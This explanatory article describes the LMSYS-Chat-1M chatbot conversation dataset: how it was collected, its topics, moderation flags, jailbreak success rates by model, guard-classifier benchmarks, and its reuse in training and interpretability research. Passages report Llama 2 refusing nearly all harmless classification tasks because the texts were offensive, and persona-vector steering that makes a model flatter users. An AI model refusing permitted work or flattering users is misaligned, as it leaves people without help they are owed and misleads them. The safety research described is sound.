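# LMSYS-Chat-1M: a public dataset of one million conversations with chatbots

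## What is LMSYS-Chat-1M, and whose conversations does it hold?

LMSYS-Chat-1M is a public dataset of one million conversations between visitors to a free website and 25 large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots. An academic group called LMSYS ran the website, collected the conversations from April to August 2023, and released them that September.

LMSYS, short for Large Model Systems, started in 2023 as a collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. It had an early success with Vicuna, a chatbot released on 30 March 2023. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team further trained Meta's LLaMA model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT.com. This training, called fine-tuning, cost around $300. Anyone could try Vicuna in an online demo.

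About a month later, LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena. A user types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. The votes feed a ranking based on Elo, the chess rating system. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues noted in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that the platform logs everything users do. They published only the votes at that point, because releasing the conversations would raise concerns about privacy and toxicity. Less than five months later, mostly the same team released a million conversations.

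Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* why logs like these were scarce. Most institutions cannot afford to host LLMs for the public. The companies that can afford it have plenty of logs but don't share them, partly for competitive reasons. A university that found the money would still struggle to attract users, because the open models it could offer were weaker than the commercial ones. LMSYS attracted users through the Arena, where the voting game and regularly updated leaderboard gave people a reason to come back. Hosting the models took several thousand hours on A100s, Nvidia's data-center chips.

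### How LMSYS collected the conversations

The service was free and required no account, and LMSYS paid nobody to use it. Visitors first had to accept terms of use that allowed LMSYS to release what they typed. They then chose one of three interfaces: a chat with a single model, a "battle" between two anonymous models that the site picked at random, or a side-by-side chat with two models they chose themselves. The dataset mixes conversations from all three.

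When the Vicuna demo opened, LMSYS filtered out inappropriate inputs with OpenAI's moderation API, an automatic classifier of harmful text. Either LMSYS later stopped filtering or the filter let a good deal through, since the same tool flagged at least one message in about 5% of the released conversations. LMSYS deliberately kept these conversations for safety research.

Each record consists of a conversation ID, the name of the model, the full text of the exchange, a language tag and the moderation API's output for each message. Placeholders replace many personal names, so Zheng and colleagues' description of the text as raw is not quite right. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, found these placeholders in 28.2% of the conversations.

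The omissions matter more for research. *RAW* (2026), a study of how users react when a chatbot refuses a request, points out that the release has no timestamps, user identifiers or sampling settings, although users could adjust how random a model's replies were. Researchers therefore can't tell from the records whether ten similar prompts came from ten people or one, and they can't follow a user from one conversation to the next. WildChat, a comparable public dataset of ChatGPT conversations, includes hashed IP addresses and rough locations. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), which builds on WildChat, describes LMSYS-Chat-1M as limited in metadata by comparison.

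### The numbers

Zheng and colleagues compare their dataset with three earlier ones. Anthropic HH comes from paid crowdworkers who chatted with a model and marked the better reply. OpenAssistant covers 35 languages, and Chatbot Arena here refers to a smaller dataset that LMSYS released in July 2023. A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads, and here they follow Llama 2's way of splitting text.

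| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chatbot Arena | OpenAssistant | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 33,000 | 66,497 | 338,704 |
| Models | 25 | 20 | not given | 1 |
| Users | 210,479 | 13,383 | 13,500 | 143 |
| Languages | 154 | 96 | 35 | 1 |
| Turns per conversation | 2.0 | 1.2 | not given | 2.3 |
| Tokens per prompt | 69.5 | 52.3 | 36.9 | 18.9 |
| Tokens per reply | 214.5 | 189.5 | 214.2 | 78.9 |
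| Human preferences | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The increase in users is at least as striking as the increase in conversations. Only 143 people wrote all of the Anthropic prompts, while LMSYS-Chat-1M lists 210,479 users. However, these users are IP addresses. An office can share one address and a single phone can use several, so the number of people could be higher or lower. Each address has just under five conversations on average. The language counts may also contain errors, since a program called Polyglot assigned the tags automatically. English is the most common language, followed by Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish.

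The dataset's conversations are unevenly spread across its 25 models. Vicuna-13B, the 13-billion-parameter version of LMSYS's own chatbot, accounts for 490,712 conversations, or 49%, because Vicuna was the website's default. Koala and Alpaca, chatbots from Berkeley and Stanford, come next, and Alpaca-13B has only 62,469. GPT-4 has 7,304 and Claude 2 has 2,241. Zheng and colleagues say that the prompts are valuable on their own and that anyone can regenerate the answers with a better model. This works for opening messages but less well for follow-ups, which often react to the previous reply. A complaint about a mistake by Vicuna makes little sense after a reply from a model that did not make it.

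### What people asked about

To find out what the conversations were about, Zheng and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 English ones and extracted all the user prompts, including follow-ups. They dropped prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536. They then used an embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups, each centered on the average of its points, divided the prompts into 20 groups. The team had GPT-4 summarize the common topic of the 100 prompts nearest the center of each group.

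Five of the 20 clusters concerned coding and software, and the authors concluded that most questions were about these topics. Three clusters held unsafe topics. Most of the rest covered everyday uses such as general knowledge, business questions and help with writing. Two clusters contained many near-identical prompts built on the same template. The authors suspected that someone had generated these with a script and submitted them in batches.

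The coding result does not describe the whole dataset well. *How2Everything* (2026), a project on step-by-step instructions, sorted the conversations with a classifier based on the categories OpenAI had used for a report on ChatGPT, and put only 13.2% of them under computer programming. The two figures measure different things, because the clusters covered English prompts of medium length and grouped them by subject. A factual question about a piece of software could fall in a software cluster, while the later classifier filed it under "specific information". Still, the gap between a majority and 13.2% is large, and the classifier's figure is a better measure of how often people wanted help with programming.

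### How far "real-world" holds

The paper's title calls the conversations "real-world", and the program of ICLR 2024, the machine-learning conference that accepted it as a spotlight poster, lists it as *RealChat-1M*. The conversations are real in the sense that people held them with working chatbots for their own purposes, whereas crowdworkers follow instructions for pay. According to the paper, though, they may not resemble ordinary chatbot use, because most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out the latest models, and people in other walks of life might behave differently.

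*How2Everything* offers the most direct check, since it puts the same categories side by side for ChatGPT (from OpenAI's own report), LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. These are some of the 23 categories, in percent of conversations:

| Type of request | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ChatGPT | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 13.5 | 18.3 | 8.7 |
| Tutoring or teaching | 7.1 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| Health and self-care | 1.4 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
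| Programming | 13.2 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Greetings and small talk | 5.8 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| Writing fiction | 7.1 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Games and role play | 3.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Questions about the model itself | 4.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Visitors to the LMSYS site asked the model about itself nearly twelve times as often as ChatGPT users did (last row), as one would expect of people trying out a chatbot. They also programmed three times as much, wrote five times as much fiction, and asked about their health a quarter as often. Some of the gap surely reflects dates and products rather than people, since the LMSYS conversations are from 2023 and the ChatGPT report is from 2025. But the gap is still large, and about 32% of the LMSYS conversations would have to change type to match ChatGPT's mix, calculated across all 23 categories. The figure for WildChat is almost the same, so a researcher who switches from one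 public dataset to the other gets a different skew of about the same size.

Topics explain only part of the difference. Suh and Chang trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset a conversation came from, after hiding the chatbot's replies and deleting telltale markers such as the name placeholders. It was right for 78.7% of English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, compared with 50% for random guessing. When they selected subsets of the two datasets with the same mix of purposes, topics, follow-up patterns and lengths, accuracy fell only to 74.9%. The two groups of users therefore write differently in ways that these categories mostly don't capture.

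The same method also distinguished LMSYS-Chat-1M from conversations that Chatbot Arena's successor site collected in 2025, with 77.4% accuracy. So even the platform's later traffic does not look much like the 2023 sample. The models, the period and the collection method all changed together, and Suh and Chang do not isolate which caused the difference. Their test also cannot show which dataset is representative.

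The dataset also contains scripted prompts. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of registration let in a lot of duplicate and low-quality material, which they chose not to filter so that the data would "reflect the real-world distribution". Yet under their topic chart they warn that it may not reflect real-world topics, because of the templated prompts. Both statements can be true. The duplicates are needed to study the traffic a free chatbot site gets, but anyone studying what people care about has to remove them first so that one person running a script isn't counted as many people.

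Some of the templates are easy to spot. Suh and Chang found the text "[your answer]" in 1.1% of the conversations. *RAW* reproduces two prompts from the Vicuna-13B logs, one asking the model to say something bad while cursing at neighbors and the other to say something harmful while destroying someone's house, each in no more than 50 words. These read like someone's safety test running through a list. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also found huge spikes in WildChat's later traffic from identical templates for jobs such as translation, and left out everything from September 2024 onward to avoid most of them.

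### Earlier and later releases

LMSYS first released conversations two months before LMSYS-Chat-1M. Its *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) announced 33,000 Arena battles from April to June 2023, each with the user's vote, an anonymized user ID and a timestamp. LMSYS-Chat-1M is thirty times larger but has no votes, user IDs or timestamps. LMSYS held back the votes because it wanted to check their quality first. The smaller release is more useful for studying which answers people prefer or how one person's habits change.

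In the 2023 paper the authors said they were considering a fresh dump of conversations every quarter, and that they were looking for sponsors to make this possible. No such series followed. The later releases came at irregular intervals and mostly served to study votes:

- a set of 57,477 preferences, which *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) used to test how fragile the rankings are;
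- 106,000 battles from June to August 2024, by the count in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025);
- 24,000 conversations with models that can search the web, along with 12,000 votes, from *Search Arena* (2025);
- 140,000 text conversations with votes, which LMArena (2025) collected between 17 April and 25 July 2025.

In 2026 Arena also published the full history of its leaderboards, which contains scores and no conversations.

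Chatbot Arena moved to its own site in September 2024, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). Its founders set up a company in April 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported. The company has called itself Arena since January 2026, when it said it had 60 million conversations a month. At that rate, the site collects a million conversations, as many as LMSYS-Chat-1M holds, about every twelve hours. The public sees very little of this data, but model developers may ask for 20% of the data that involves their own models, under the policy that *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes.

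## What does the dataset show about unsafe use, and how reliable are its labels?

OpenAI's moderation API flagged about 5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and Zheng and colleagues kept the flagged conversations so that researchers could study how people misuse chatbots and how the chatbots respond.

LMSYS ran every user prompt and model reply through the API, which scores each message for several kinds of harm and flags any that violate one of its categories. One flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation, which makes longer conversations more likely to be flagged. A conversation can be flagged for the model's offensive reply even if the user asked something innocent.

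| Category | Flagged conversations | Share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 39% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 7% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 2% |
| Any category | 54,427 | 100% |

The category counts add up to 69,088 because many conversations fall into more than one category. The categories are also broad. Zheng and colleagues' definitions, written for their own experiments with these categories, count any text that depicts death or injury as "violence" and anything meant to arouse as "sexual". Those definitions would include a murder scene for a novel and ordinary erotica, so the table doesn't reliably show how many people wanted help with something dangerous.

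The API also fails to flag many potentially harmful conversations. Zheng and colleagues found these when they read through samples, and they warned that the real total is probably higher than 54,427.

### The 2023 moderation experiment

Because of these misses, the team tried to build a better detector from the data. For each of the five categories, they took the 1,000 top flagged messages, added 1,000 random ordinary messages, and had GPT-4 write an explanation for each label. They then fine-tuned a small Vicuna model on these explanations, plus 3,000 ShareGPT conversations for variety, to make Vicuna-moderator-7B.

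The test used 110 hand-labelled messages that version 005 of the API had not flagged. Twenty-five were harmless. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall, the share of harmful messages that it flags. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a detector needs both to be high to score well. Each model except the API was tested twice, once with instructions only and once with a worked example added.

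| Detector | Instructions only | With one example |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, before fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Vicuna-moderator-7B | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Claude 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Moderation API, version 006 | 0.36 | not tested |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, since the score rose from 0.35 to 0.65. It is harder to tell from 110 messages whether the small model matched GPT-4, as the paper says, because a handful of different answers would close or double the gap. Llama 2 refused nearly all the tasks, apparently because the messages it had to classify were offensive, so its score of zero is little evidence of how well it can recognize harm.

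The API's low score is probably due in part to how the test was built, using only harmful messages that version 005 of the API had missed. A detector that catches 90% of all harmful messages would score zero on a test made entirely from the other 10%, and a much worse detector that makes different mistakes would score higher. The team tested version 006, which caught some of the messages 005 had missed but probably shared many of its weaknesses. None of the other models was tested on its own failures. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 and a fine-tuned Vicuna could catch harmful messages the API missed, but not which detector would do best on the site's ordinary traffic.

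### The 50-conversation safety benchmark

The team also used the logs to test chatbots against jailbreaks. They selected 50 jailbreak attempts, five from the conversations with each of ten models, and submitted them to several models. An attempt counted as successful if version 006 of the API flagged the reply. The success rate was 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat, 18% for Claude 2, 34% for both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, 66% for Vicuna-13B and 74% for Alpaca-13B.

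With 50 attempts, each reply is worth two percentage points, so Llama 2 and Claude 2 differ by only one reply. The gap between those two and the open models without safety training is far too large to be due to chance. The absolute rates are less reliable, because the replies were judged by the same API that had scored 0.36 on the team's own test. Any harmful reply it missed was counted as safe, and its categories did not cover some harms, such as advice on committing fraud.

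### Do the models differ, or their users?

Zheng and colleagues also broke the flags down by model for the full dataset. They called a conversation a jailbreak "attempt" if the API flagged any user message in it, and a "success" if it flagged any reply. These terms are loose, since a plain request for erotica counts as an attempt. The percentages here are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply |
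|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 (3.2%) | 13,463 (2.7%) |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 (4.9%) | 2,112 (3.4%) |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 (22.8%) | 6,721 (21.6%) |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 (2.8%) | 53 (0.2%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 (2.3%) | 94 (1.2%) |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 (5.0%) | 109 (1.5%) |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 78 (3.5%) | 18 (0.8%) |

Users sent flagged messages to Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B-chat at about the same rate, but the share of conversations in which the API flagged a reply was fifteen times as large for Vicuna.

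Users' messages to Vicuna-33B were flagged seven times as often as those to Vicuna-13B, a smaller version of the same chatbot. Vicuna-33B accounts for 3% of the dataset but at least 13% of all flagged conversations. The difference could come from the users, who write the messages, or from the model, which can encourage them to continue.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, found a way to separate the effect of who uses a model, and for what, from the effect of the model's replies. A user writes the first message before the model has said anything. If the differences between models appear mainly in those first messages, the models must be attracting different users or different kinds of test. If the differences appear only later, the models' replies may be causing them.

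Their audit covers the 777,453 English conversations, which contain about 1.5 million user messages, and focuses on hostility and pressure toward the chatbot. It compares the API's harassment and hate flags with a detector that uses a list of word patterns in eight categories, including insults, threats and phrases typical of jailbreaks.

The two detectors mostly flagged different messages. The word list flagged 31,755 and the API flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 were flagged by both. By these counts, the detectors agreed on 97.2% of all messages, mainly because both left nearly everything unflagged. Two detectors flagging messages at random at these rates would agree on 96.8%. Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most possible beyond chance, is 0.12 here, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

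Zeng and colleagues attribute this mostly to the detectors' different targets. The API looks for offensive text, whoever it is about. The researchers had an LLM judge 223 messages that the API had flagged for harassment or hate but the word list had not. Only 18 (8.1%) attacked the chatbot. Most of the others asked it to produce something offensive, such as a racist joke. A jailbreak phrase may contain no offensive words, so the API does not flag it.

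Some of the disagreement is error, however. The judge upheld 82.4% of the sampled matches for jailbreak phrases but only 11.5% for profanity and 1.3% for hate. Only 35% of the messages flagged by both detectors were hostile to the chatbot. The audit's estimate, after correcting for false alarms, is that 0.90% of user messages mistreat the chatbot, including attempts to pressure it. The dataset's 21,167 harassment flags are therefore a poor measure of how many people insulted a chatbot.

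### First messages and later ones

The audit compared models using the API's harassment and hate flags because the same classifier had labelled every model's conversations. Among the 24 models with at least 2,000 English conversations, the share with a flagged user message ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to about 13 times that, 7.21%, for FastChat-T5-3B, a small open model.

Most of the difference between models in flag rates was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied. The share of first messages flagged ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% depending on the model, while the share for messages that followed a reply ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%. The lowest first-message rate is based on only six flagged messages, so the audit also compares the spread across all the models. The standard deviation of the rates was 1.14 times the mean for first messages and 0.44 times the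 mean for later ones.

Repeated prompts exaggerate the difference. Of 775,572 first messages, only 291,112 were distinct. Some repetition is harmless, since many people open with "hello" and the site's side-by-side modes send the same prompt to two models. But if these pairs were the only repetition, there would be at least half as many distinct prompts as messages, and 291,112 is well below half. Scripts and copied templates must account for some of the rest. With each prompt counted once, the spread in first messages fell to 0.88 times the mean, still twice the figure for later messages.

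So the differences in hostility came mainly from who, or what, used each model. This explanation can reasonably extend to Vicuna-33B, although the audit's split covers harassment and hate, while 6,279 of Vicuna-33B's 6,721 conversations with flagged replies were flagged as sexual. Vicuna-13B was the site's default, while users who wanted a larger model had to select it. A few persistent users could also have supplied many of the 7,083 conversations, because Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicates from these counts.

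Arena battles would allow a better test of the hostility gap, because the models are anonymous and users' first messages can't depend on them. If the gap disappeared in battles, self-selection would be the obvious cause. But the release does not mark which conversations were battles. It also lacks timestamps, so researchers can't separate a model's effect from that of the weeks when it was online.

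Once a conversation is under way, the model's replies do seem to affect user hostility a little. The audit looked at 721,020 model replies, each paired with the user's next message. The word list flagged 3.16% of the messages that followed an apology, compared with 1.66% of the rest. The odds of a hostile message were 1.56 times as high after an apology when refusals, reply length and position in the conversation were held constant. They were 1.25 times as high after also adjusting for whether the user had already been hostile.

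Zeng and colleagues suspect that empty apologies annoy people, and 56.6% of the genuine apologies they checked came without a real answer. But models often apologize after failing at something, and the failure, rather than the apology, may annoy the user. Across models the relationship was reversed, and those that apologized more received less hostility after their replies. These logs can't settle the question, but an experiment that varied the apology and kept the answer the same could.

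The audit has other weaknesses, which its authors acknowledge. It covers only English. A single LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, made the main validation judgments, judging each message without the rest of the conversation. One author rechecked 107 items and agreed with the model on 83% to 100% of them, depending on the task, but profanity was the only word-list category rechecked. The same author read 29 messages that neither detector had caught and found four that should have counted. That sample is too small for a good estimate of how much the detectors miss, but it suggests they miss a fair amount.

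### ToxicChat: what human readers found

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a separate dataset from the same Vicuna demo, gives a better idea of what the API misses because people labelled much of it. The researchers took a random sample of first messages from 30 March to 12 April 2023, kept the English ones, and marked each as toxic or not and, separately, as a jailbreak or not. The dataset has 10,166 messages, of which 7.10% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaks.

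Four researchers labelled the messages. They agreed on 96.11% of a trial set of 720, though again chance could produce most of that agreement, since two people who each marked 7% of messages as toxic at random would agree on about 87%. To save work, they used Perspective API, another automatic toxicity detector, to label messages with very low scores as non-toxic. In the trial, this would have missed one of 48 toxic messages. Lin and colleagues report in their blog post on the dataset that people labelled 5,634 messages, so the program supplied a little under half of the labels.

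On the human-labelled part of the test half, 84.3% of the messages that the moderation API flagged were toxic (its precision), but it caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages (its recall) and 10.5% of the jailbreaks. A modest language model that Lin and colleagues trained on the other half of ToxicChat found 68.7% of the toxic messages. The same model found 37.2% when trained on a mixture of six earlier toxicity datasets. Much of that older material came from social media, where people tend to be openly abusive, whereas chatbot users often put an offensive request politely.

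In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a flag is therefore decent evidence of offensive content, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the content is inoffensive. Multiplying the 5% by nine would still not give a reliable estimate of the true rate. ToxicChat's figures imply that the API would flag about 1% of first messages, whereas the audit found flags on 4.03% of first messages in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M. The traffic, the amount of repetition and possibly the API itself differed between the two datasets. ToxicChat's definition of toxicity also differs from OpenAI's categories.

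### How newer classifiers score on ToxicChat

Developers still use ToxicChat to test guard models, which check prompts before a chatbot answers them. Two recent papers give a good range of results. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for finance, medicine and law and compares it with existing ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, which generates arguments for both a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt before classifying it. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

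| Classifier | Trained on ToxicChat? | F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | No | 25.4 | Choi and colleagues |
| OpenAI moderation API | No | 61.4 | Islam and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 53.7 | Choi and colleagues |
| WildGuard | No | 70.7 | Choi and colleagues |
| ExpGuard | No | 74.7 | Choi and colleagues |
| ARBITER, trained on WildGuardMix | No | 68.0 | Islam and colleagues |
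| ARBITER, trained on AEGIS2.0 | No | 71.8 | Islam and colleagues |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Partly | 74.8 | Islam and colleagues |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large | Yes | 82.2 | Islam and colleagues |
| ARBITER, trained on ToxicChat | Yes | 82.3 | Islam and colleagues |

The two scores for the moderation API are hard to reconcile. *ToxicChat* reported 20.6 in 2023, while Islam and colleagues used a version of the dataset called ToxicChat0124. A newer version or a lower flagging threshold could explain the difference, so small differences between papers mean very little. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* repeated the higher figure in October 2026.

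Training on ToxicChat improves scores more than a newer design does. ARBITER gains 10 to 14 points from this training, and then beats ToxicChat-T5-Large, an older classifier from the ToxicChat project, by less than a tenth of a point. Part of the gain probably comes from learning how four particular researchers labeled messages, which may not help a guard elsewhere. Scores from models that have seen the training half may therefore overstate how well they would work on other data. For example, *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its guard on 2,853 ToxicChat messages after training it on a mixture that included ToxicChat's training data.

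ExpGuard's score of 74.7 may have a milder version of the same problem. Choi and colleagues trained it partly on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from the same website as ToxicChat and overlaps with its collection period in April 2023, so some test messages could have been in the training data. They also used the moderation API's labels to sort the LMSYS prompts into harmful and harmless pools, but three LLMs then categorized the training examples, and they kept only the examples that at least two of the LLMs put in the same category.

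Errors in the test labels can also make a guard look worse than it is. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that its smaller model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts across seven safety benchmarks, but 3.1% after its developers reassessed the labels under their own written rules. The developers have an interest in a lower rate, so an independent group would need to repeat the check.

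## What have researchers and companies built with it?

Besides the moderation experiment, Zheng and colleagues tried to build a chatbot from the data. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had not yet trained to chat. They trained HighQuality-7B on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. For Upvote-7B, they used users' votes to select 39,000 conversations with open models.

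They tested both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | None | none | 42.4 | 3.95 |
| Upvote-7B | LMSYS, open models' answers | 19 million | 45.0 | 5.86 |
| HighQuality-7B | LMSYS, OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers | 33 million | 47.7 | 6.03 |
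| Vicuna-7B | ShareGPT | 370 million | 49.8 | 6.17 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | Meta's own | not given | 45.8 | 6.27 |

HighQuality-7B scored close to Vicuna after training on about one-eleventh as much text. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the site's prompts were about as good as ShareGPT's, and they attributed Upvote-7B's lower scores to the open models' weaker answers.

The evidence about answers is weaker, because Upvote-7B and HighQuality-7B also differed in their training prompts and amount of training text. A cleaner test would use the same prompts for both models and change only the answers. Even the open models' answers helped a lot, with Upvote-7B gaining 92% as much as HighQuality-7B on MT-Bench and about half as much on MMLU.

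Both gains may be inflated. Zheng and colleagues warn that the conversations may include questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, which is quite likely because people used the site to test chatbots. A model trained on those questions could score well without being any better at new ones.

### Companies kept the prompts and replaced the answers

Companies have since followed Zheng and colleagues' suggestion to have better models answer the dataset's prompts. Google DeepMind's Gemma Team reported in *Gemma 2* (2024) that they used "the prompts, but not the answers" to fine-tune their open models. A larger model wrote most of the answers in their training data.

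The team also filtered the synthetic data for personal information, toxic output, duplicates and "mistaken self-identification". Keeping the original answers would have worsened the last problem, because Vicuna-13B wrote about half of them and a model trained on them might introduce itself as Vicuna. The team's ablation experiments concern distillation and model design, so they don't measure how much the LMSYS prompts helped.

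NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company used LMSYS prompts in training. NVIDIA generated most of its prompts with another model, then added LMSYS prompts to better reflect what real users ask. It removed prompts flagged as potentially unsafe from supervised training, where the model learns to imitate an answer. It kept them for preference training, where the model learns which of two answers is better, to teach the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. If NVIDIA relied on the flags that came with the dataset, many unsafe prompts will have stayed in the supervised training data.

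NVIDIA also compared the LMSYS prompts with its synthetic ones. The open model Mixtral answered both sets, and a reward model trained to predict human ratings scored the answers for helpfulness. The answers to LMSYS prompts scored lower on average, and NVIDIA inferred that these prompts were harder and more complex. Some answers may instead have scored low because the prompts were unclear or Mixtral declined the requests.

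The dataset was still in use in December 2025. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to generate new answers to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The model that wrote each answer then played the user and continued the conversation. This avoids follow-ups that refer to the replaced answers, but it loses what real users said next.

Generating new answers to the dataset's prompts can introduce problems. NVIDIA found that some of the models it used to write synthetic data occasionally produced nationalistic language, and it removed examples with phrases such as "our nation". Replacing the answers also leaves open whether the site's visitors had agreed to commercial reuse of their prompts.

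### Arena-Hard-200 and its successors

Zheng and colleagues also searched the conversations for prompts that could separate strong models from weaker ones. Most chat prompts are too simple for this, since almost any model can answer a prompt like "hello". The researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate Arena prompts from 1 to 10 on how well they would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness.

To check the ratings, the researchers took 50 prompts rated above 8 and 50 rated below 2, along with the users' votes. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on 26 of the high-rated prompts (52%) and 11 of the low-rated ones (22%), a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Arena users can also declare a tie, so the 22% doesn't mean that GPT-3.5-Turbo was the better model on low-rated prompts.

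The team then kept the 200 prompts that GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and GPT-4 all rated 9 or higher, and called the set Arena-Hard-200. When GPT-4 graded the answers, the gap between proprietary and open models was wider than on MT-Bench. Some of that gap could be due to bias, since GPT-4 helped choose the prompts and its own answers were among those it graded.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a paper with several of the same authors, later turned the method behind those 200 prompts into an automated pipeline called BenchBuilder. The team started with 200,000 Arena prompts, removed duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities it showed, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. This rating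 step cost about $500. The team dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics averaging below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics to make a 500-prompt benchmark called Arena-Hard-Auto.

Among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of the pairs of models, meaning that the confidence intervals of their scores did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6%. The two benchmarks were closer in how well they matched the human ranking from the Arena, with rank correlations of 93.2% for Arena-Hard-Auto and 89.9% for MT-Bench.

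A second experiment gives better evidence that choosing the prompts this way helps. Li and colleagues ran BenchBuilder on WildChat and compared 250 of the selected prompts with 250 random ones. The rank correlation with the Arena was 91.5% for the selected prompts and 45.5% for the random ones.

Developers were still using versions of the benchmark in 2026. NVIDIA reported scores on Arena-Hard-V2 in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can train other models, includes a version of the benchmark for writing.

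### Studying what happens inside a model

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these activations that correspond to a concept or a kind of behavior. Three projects have used LMSYS-Chat-1M for this.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) studies traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. To find the vector for a trait, the researchers prompt a model to give some answers that show the trait and some that don't, then take the difference between the activations for the two sets. Adding the sycophancy vector to the activations makes the model flatter the user, which is good evidence that the vector affects behavior and isn't just correlated with it.

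Persona vectors can also help predict which traits a model will pick up from its training data. The researchers give each training example a "projection difference", an estimate of how much training on that example would strengthen a trait, based on how the example activates the trait's persona vector. They tried this first on datasets they had built to induce bad traits, such as math problems with wrong answers, and then on LMSYS-Chat-1M, which wasn't designed to induce them.

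For the LMSYS test, the researchers selected conversations with high, low and random projection differences and fine-tuned models on each group. Models trained on the high group showed more of the trait than those trained on the random group, and models trained on the low group typically showed less. The random group served as a control, because fine-tuning on any set of old chatbot replies might change a model's behavior.

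The pattern held even after an LLM removed the conversations that openly showed the trait. The vectors also flagged some examples that an LLM judge had missed. Some requests for romantic or sexual role play activated the sycophancy vector, and replies to vague questions encouraged hallucination, perhaps because the chatbot had filled in the missing details.

**Crosscoders.** In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied what chat training changes inside a model. They compared Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after that training, using a crosscoder, a small network that learns one dictionary of concepts for both versions. They trained the crosscoder on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and web pages from FineWeb.

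Each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, has two vectors, one per model, and a strength that varies with the text. The crosscoder approximates a model's activations by multiplying each latent's vector for that model by the latent's strength, then adding the results and a constant. If a latent's vector for the base model is near zero, the latent's concept appears to exist only in the chat model.

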